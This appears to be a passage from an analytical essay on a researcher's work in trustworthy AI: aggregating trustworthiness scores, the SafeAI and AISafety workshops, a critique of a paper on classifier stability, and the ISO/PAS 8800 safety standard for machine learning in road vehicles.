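A few stickers on a stop sign should not make a model classify it as another sign. However, the model cannot give the same answer for every pair of inputs closer than *δ*. If a picture of a stop sign changes into a picture of a speed-limit sign in steps smaller than *δ*, the answer has to change at some step. For robustness over a whole data set, the authors instead require the outputs for neighbouring inputs to converge, and they admit that this may be infeasible to verify. Pedroza returned to close neighbours in a 2024 paper on stability.

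#### How an average can hide a failure

The most common way to carry out the fourth step is a weighted average. Suppose a buyer compares two systems and gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, explainability 0.3 and robustness 0.2.

| | Accuracy | Explainability | Robustness | Weighted average | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.425 |
| System B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

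System A has the best average because its two high scores offset its robustness score of 0.20, which might mean that a few stickers are enough to fool it.

Mattioli and colleagues criticize the weighted average because it treats the criteria as independent, when in practice they interact. For example, high accuracy is worth much less if a sticker can make the system fail. They propose functions such as the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every group of criteria as well as to each criterion.

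The calculation starts from the lowest score. System A scores at least 0.20 on all three criteria, and the full set has a weight of 1, so this contributes 0.20. Only accuracy and explainability reach 0.95, which is 0.75 higher. The weighted average in effect gives that pair a weight of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the result is 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.80. A buyer who thinks accuracy and explainability matter little without robustness can set the pair's weight at 0.3. System A's result is then 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425, which is lower than System B's.

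The number of weights grows quickly as criteria are added. Every group of criteria needs its own weight, except the empty group, which always counts 0, and the full group, which always counts 1. Three criteria therefore need six weights, and ten need 1,022. The Choquet integral also does not guarantee that an unacceptable score on one criterion will show in the overall score, since that depends on the weights that people choose. Where a quality is indispensable, a minimum score that every system must reach is simpler and harder to get around.

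The paper leaves this fourth step as "work in progress" and gives no overall score for any real system. A journal article by the same eight people, *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs* (2024), concentrates on the attributes and their indicators. Mattioli then took up the fourth step with Gonzalez and other co-authors, but without Pedroza, in *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (2024). Their approach uses an arithmetic in which taking the larger or smaller of two numbers replaces addition, and they apply it to robustness, uncertainty and monitoring.

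### SafeAI and AISafety

Both conference papers with Mattioli appeared at SafeAI, a workshop Pedroza was helping to run. SafeAI takes place alongside the winter conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its summer counterpart, AISafety, takes place at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Both workshops publish their papers free online.

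In 2021 Huáscar Espinoza of CEA-List was listed first on SafeAI's organising committee, and Pedroza was not on it. That August Pedroza was the last of nine editors of the AISafety proceedings, and Espinoza was the first. In February 2022 CEUR Workshop Proceedings published the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)*, with Pedroza as first editor and Espinoza as fifth. By then Espinoza had moved to ECSEL JU, a European partnership for electronics research. The order of names and the timing of Espinoza's move suggest, but do not confirm, that Pedroza succeeded Espinoza as CEA-List's lead organiser.

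Pedroza remained the first-named editor for SafeAI in Washington in February 2023 and for AISafety in Vienna in 2022, Macau in 2023 and Jeju, South Korea, in 2024. The Macau meeting also covered safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward without taking dangerous actions while learning. Pedroza had moved to Ansys by the time the Macau proceedings came out.

The group around them changed little. Those who took part throughout included José Hernández-Orallo (Universitat Politècnica de València), Xiaowei Huang (University of Liverpool), Xin Cynthia Chen (University of Hong Kong, then ETH Zurich), John McDermid (University of York), Mauricio Castillo-Effen (the defence company Lockheed Martin) and Richard Mallah (the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology).

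This mixture was deliberate. The call for papers for AISafety (2022) describes the foundations of traditional safety engineering as inadequate for machine learning that acts in the physical world with growing autonomy. It invites work on standards and certification, but also on corrigibility (whether people can correct or stop an AI system) and reward hacking (when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted). It also calls for research connecting the safety of current systems with that of artificial general intelligence, AI with broad, human-like abilities.

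SafeAI's *Program* (2022) covers the same range. Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center gave a keynote on certifying machine learning for aircraft, and Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen presented a poster on near-term AI as a factor in existential risk. Each main session ended in a debate opened by discussants, whose job was to review the papers critically. Pedroza was a discussant for safe reinforcement learning, together with Bucknall and John Burden of the University of Cambridge.

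Pedroza also opened the meeting. In the slides, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) warn that anyone could harshly criticise any paper there, because in a field with so many perspectives, each author has probably missed something. They continue: "please do be critical, but temper your criticism with constructive discussions".

Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* that the following year's committee accepted 17 of 48 submissions as full papers and another 11 as posters. Stuart Russell, Song-Chun Zhu and Mark Nitzberg held a panel on artificial general intelligence and alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want. Another panel discussed Confiance.ai, and Martin Rothfelder of Siemens spoke about driverless regional trains.

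At least two members of the programme committee reviewed each paper, and they could see the authors' names. The trustworthiness paper listed the workshop's lead organiser and two committee members, Mattioli and Agnès Delaborde, among its authors. Organisers often submit to their own workshops, and nothing suggests that anyone reviewed their own work. Still, acceptance there is weaker evidence of independent scrutiny than acceptance elsewhere would be.

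According to the summaries, systems can have different levels of safety and people different ethical standards, so engineers need to consider technical and ethical choices together. This view is hard to attribute to Pedroza personally, because eight people signed the 2023 text and ten signed the 2024 one, which repeats the 2023 introduction almost word for word. Organising the workshops also does not show that Pedroza agreed with the papers, on existential risk or anything else. Pedroza's own publications from these years are about engineering.

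The 2024 call for the AISafety workshop added generative AI and large language models, which can harm people through untruthful answers even when they don't control a vehicle. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, report that the workshop, which authors had to attend in person, accepted 8 of 11 submissions. One session covered generative AI and included a paper on detecting machine-written text. The two keynotes covered certifying machine learning for aviation and the findings of Confiance.ai.

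## Stability of classifiers and road-vehicle standards at Ansys and Synopsys (2024–2026)

Judging by the affiliations on workshop pages, Pedroza moved from CEA-List to Ansys in 2023, probably in the spring. Pedroza and colleagues' summary of that February's SafeAI workshop still lists Pedroza at CEA-List. The AISafety call for papers, with deadlines in May, lists Pedroza at Ansys, although the organisers may have updated the page later. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) published the Macau papers on 14 October in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023*, with Pedroza's new affiliation.

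Ansys sells software that engineers use to simulate how a product will behave before they build it. Synopsys sells chip-design software and ready-made circuit designs. Synopsys completed its purchase of Ansys on 17 July 2025 (Synopsys, 2025).

### Stable points

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. If a tiny change in an input can move it to another class, noise in a sensor may be enough to change what a car does. In *On the Conditions for Domain Stability for Machine Learning*, Pedroza (2024) works out mathematically which inputs keep their class under such small changes.

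The paper starts with a set *S* of possible inputs and a distance between them. The ball *B*(*x*, *δ*) contains every input closer to *x* than *δ*. The inputs fall into classes that do not overlap, and a classifier *M* is a function that gives all members of a class the same label and members of different classes different labels. An input *x* in class *D* is a stable point if it meets three conditions:

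1. *M* gives *x* the label of *D*.
2. For some *δ* > 0, every input in *B*(*x*, *δ*) belongs to *D* and gets that label too.
3. Every smaller ball around *x* contains at least one other input.

Suppose a car brakes when its sensor measures an obstacle less than 4 metres away. An input of 3 metres is stable with a margin of 1, because the car also brakes at every distance between 2 and 4 metres. At 3.8 metres the margin is only 0.2. An input of exactly 4 metres is not stable, because the car doesn't brake at 4 metres but does at any shorter distance. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres, the car will still brake for an obstacle at 3 metres, but it may read 3.8 as 4.1 and fail to brake.

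Any margin above zero satisfies the definition, so 3.9999 metres also counts as stable. Pedroza suggests setting *δ* to a multiple of the computer's rounding precision, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the usual 64-bit format. That is far too small to be useful in a car, where *δ* should be based on the sensor's error. The support vector machines in Pedroza's master's thesis were also fitted to have a wide margin, but it was measured from the training examples.

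### When a class leaves no room for another

A set is dense in *S* if every ball around every point of *S* contains a member of the set. Pedroza's first lemma is that *D* has no stable points if the points outside *D* form a dense set. If *x* were a stable point of *D*, some ball around *x* would lie entirely inside *D*. This is impossible because the set outside *D* is dense, so every ball around *x* contains a point outside *D*.

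Pedroza's example sorts the numbers from 0 to 1 into fractions, such as 1/3, and irrational numbers, such as √2/2. Every ball contains both kinds, so neither class has a stable point. A second lemma extends the result to any number of classes that together cover *S*. If one class is dense, none of the others has a stable point.

The lemmas are correct, but they don't support Pedroza's conclusion that stability requires the absence of dense sets in the classifier's domain. Suppose one class is the interval from 0 to 1 without 0.5, and the other contains only 0.5. The first class is dense, yet all its points are stable. The point 0.3, for example, has a margin of 0.2. The only unstable point is 0.5. A rangefinder that reports exactly 0 when it breaks would produce a similar pair of classes, and its ordinary readings would be stable.

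Pedroza also states as a corollary that no classifier can separate rational from irrational numbers. The lemma shows only that such a classifier has no stable point in either class. Under the paper's own definition, a function that gives the two kinds of number different labels is a classifier that separates them.

### Accumulation points and sequences

Pedroza offers two other ways to prove stability. A point *x* is an accumulation point of *D* if every ball around *x* contains a member of *D* other than *x*. A set is open if each member has a ball around it that lies inside the set. Pedroza proves that if *D* is open, and neither *D* nor the set of points outside it is dense, then the stable points of *D* are exactly the members of *D* that are accumulation points of *D*.

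A stable point has other inputs arbitrarily close to it, and all those close enough belong to *D*, so it is an accumulation point. Conversely, if *D* is open, it contains a ball around the point, which satisfies the second condition for stability. If the point is also an accumulation point, it has the close neighbours that the third condition requires.

Openness is essential here. The "don't brake" class runs from 4 to 100 metres and includes 4. The values 4.1, 4.01 and 4.001 approach 4, so 4 is an accumulation point of the class, but it is not stable because any shorter distance falls outside the class. Assuming openness also assumes most of what needs to be checked, because every member of an open class has a margin around it.

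The version with sequences is more promising. Under the same assumptions, *x* is stable if and only if every sequence of other inputs that approaches *x* has a subsequence that eventually stays in *D*. Any sequence approaching 3 metres ends up between 2 and 4, where the car brakes. The sequence 3.9, 3.99, 3.999, … approaches 4 without entering the "don't brake" class, so 4 is unstable. This test works even if *D* is not open, so it is more useful than the lemma implies.

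It does fail for isolated points, which have no other inputs within some distance. No sequence of other inputs can approach such a point, so the point passes automatically, although it breaks the third condition for stability. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that such a sequence exists.

The gap matters because a computer stores only finitely many numbers, so every input is isolated, with a small space around it. No input is then stable under the definition, although all of them pass the sequence test. Pedroza mentions finite precision but does not change the third condition. A workable version would set *δ* to the sensor's error and check whether all storable values within that distance belong to the same class.

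### A property of the task, not of the trained model

By definition, the paper's classifier gives every member of a class the right label, so stability depends only on the shape of the classes. If a trained network wrongly stops braking at 3.5 metres, the car hits the obstacle, even though 3.7 metres is still a stable point of the "brake" class.

Engineers could instead apply the definition to the classes that the network produces. Stability would then mean much the same as local robustness in the 2023 trustworthiness paper. It would not measure whether the answers are right, so a network that never brakes would count as stable everywhere.

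Pedroza calls the error-free classifier "a rough approximation" of machine-learning models and leaves the models' uncertainty for later work. Pedroza also concedes that density and accumulation are hard to verify for inputs with many dimensions (a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million).

Pedroza sketched how sequences could lead to algorithms that a computer could run, and promised the algorithms in later work. A program running them could test only some sequences, so it could find an unstable point more easily than prove that a point is stable. Pedroza's two 2026 articles do not contain the algorithms, although one lists "algorithms for validation of properties", including stability, among the things that the company's tools support.

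### From geometry to engineering

The two articles appeared on the Ansys website in May and June 2026, with Pedroza described as a principal research and development engineer in safety and security at Synopsys. They cover the practical side of the question. In Ansys' *Towards trustworthy AI/ML-based systems* (2026), Pedroza defines three properties by reference to the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions and inputs for which engineers design a component:

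- **Stability:** the algorithm gives the specified output despite disturbances within the ODD, such as noise.
- **Generalization:** it gives the specified output for inputs within the ODD that nobody used in developing it.
- **Robustness:** it remains stable for specified inputs outside the ODD.

If the ODD of a pedestrian detector includes rain but not snow, a test with raindrops on the lens checks stability, a test with people who weren't in its training data checks generalization, and a test in snow checks robustness. Because these definitions describe the algorithm, they are more useful to a tester than the 2024 definition. Pedroza here uses "stability" for what was called "robustness" in the 2023 trustworthiness paper. A supplier and a carmaker who use the words differently could agree on a requirement but test different things.

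Pedroza also explains why failure modes and effects analysis, a common safety technique, works badly on neural networks. Engineers using it take each part of a system, ask how it could fail, and follow the consequences. For example, a stuck brake valve lowers the pressure, which lengthens the stopping distance. But a neural network has layers with thousands of nodes each, and engineers don't assign each node a specific function that could fail. They can treat the whole network as one part and record that the vehicle won't brake if the network misses a pedestrian, but they can't use the analysis to trace how the error arose inside the network.

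This leaves engineers more dependent on evidence about the data and the tests, and Pedroza wants them to plan that evidence early. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Teams often assemble it after design and development. If they then find that they have hardly any pictures taken at night, they have to collect more and retrain the network. Writing the argument first would have exposed the gap before training. However, people who begin with the conclusion may look only for evidence that supports it, so somebody outside the team should try to refute the argument.

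### How ISO/PAS 8800 orders the work

Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) is Pedroza's guide to ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. The specification covers safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and its main subject is machine learning, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024). It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the second of which deals with systems that work as designed but can't handle a situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun.

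Pedroza considers it distinctive that the AI lifecycle begins with the assurance argument. The clauses then cover safety requirements, the choice of technology, data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring during use.

The argument matters so much because the specification sets few fixed requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to suit every product, so each project has to make its own case. This is sensible, but it means two carmakers can follow the same specification and accept different levels of risk.

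### One requirement from hazard to monitoring

Pedroza stresses the importance of setting thresholds but does not work one out. Pai, who spoke at SafeAI in 2022, works one out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a "No Entry" sign. A carmaker might borrow Pai's figures, since a car that misses the same sign may join a motorway in the wrong direction.

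Engineers identify the hazard under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to other standards. They decide that the system may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000, the limit Pai uses for one taxiing operation. The camera supplies 12 images as the vehicle approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses it in each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

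Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. At *p* = 0.124 this just reaches the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 1 failure in 20,000. A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten can thus be part of a system that misses very few signs.

The requirement then determines how much data the engineers need. Pai wants the measured miss rate to lie within 0.012 of the true one, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. A standard inequality gives the number of images:

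*n* ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393.

The images must be independent and typical of the conditions in the ODD. If the network misses the sign in at most 10% of them, it passes, and the engineers then test the whole car in simulation and on the road.

As with the trustworthiness scores, an average over the whole ODD can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 5% of the images show signs at night, and the network misses 60% of those but only 7% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 9.65%, so it passes, but at night it would fail to confirm about two signs in three. The carmaker must either set a separate requirement for night driving or exclude night from the ODD and make sure the system switches off after dark.

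The assumption that images are independent is another weak point. Pai defends it, but if low sun hides a sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the system either detects a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, and it then misses 1 sign in 10 instead of 1 in 20,000.

Monitoring can reveal such mistakes after the cars are on sale. A car could save its images whenever the map shows a "No Entry" sign that the camera has not confirmed. If a country introduced a new sign design, cars would save more of these images, and the carmaker would have to collect new images, retrain and retest the network, and revise the safety case. Ansys describes such periodic re-evaluation as part of the lifecycle and includes changes in the ODD among the things to look for.

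Pedroza's articles are a clear introduction to this work, but they also promote products. They match the clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 with tools for tasks such as drawing SysML models, analysing hazards and generating synthetic sensor data. They report no experiments and no car developed with this method, so they are not evidence that it makes a vehicle safer or saves engineers time.

### Where the domain has no clear edge

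Aviation is proceeding more cautiously than the car industry. Ansys notes that most car projects with machine learning aim for medium to high autonomy, while the first issue of the planned aviation standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), covers only two of the less demanding levels of assurance. According to The Air Current, the first issue will also be limited to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing the standard, planned to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

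ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI and functional safety in any industry, is also unfinished. Pedroza listed it as work in progress in May 2026, and the comment period for its third part, on examples of application, had closed on 10 April. The standard's scope is much wider, and the proposal published by BSI applies it to all types of AI technology unless the text specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning.

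Methods that start from an ODD are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Engineers can describe the roads, weather and signs that a car will meet and estimate how often each occurs. Chatbot users may ask for anything, and their requests change as they learn what the system can do, so a test set that is typical one month may not be typical the next. Closeness is also harder to define for language than for distances. "Do not brake" and "Do now brake" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings, so a system that treated them alike would be dangerous even though it was stable.

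A company can still use a general model for a narrow task. If a car uses one only to sort spoken requests into ten permitted commands, engineers can collect typical requests, measure the errors and block every other action. Pedroza's approach would suit that component well. It is much less useful for an AI agent that chooses its own steps on the open internet, where nobody can list the situations in advance or specify the right output for each.
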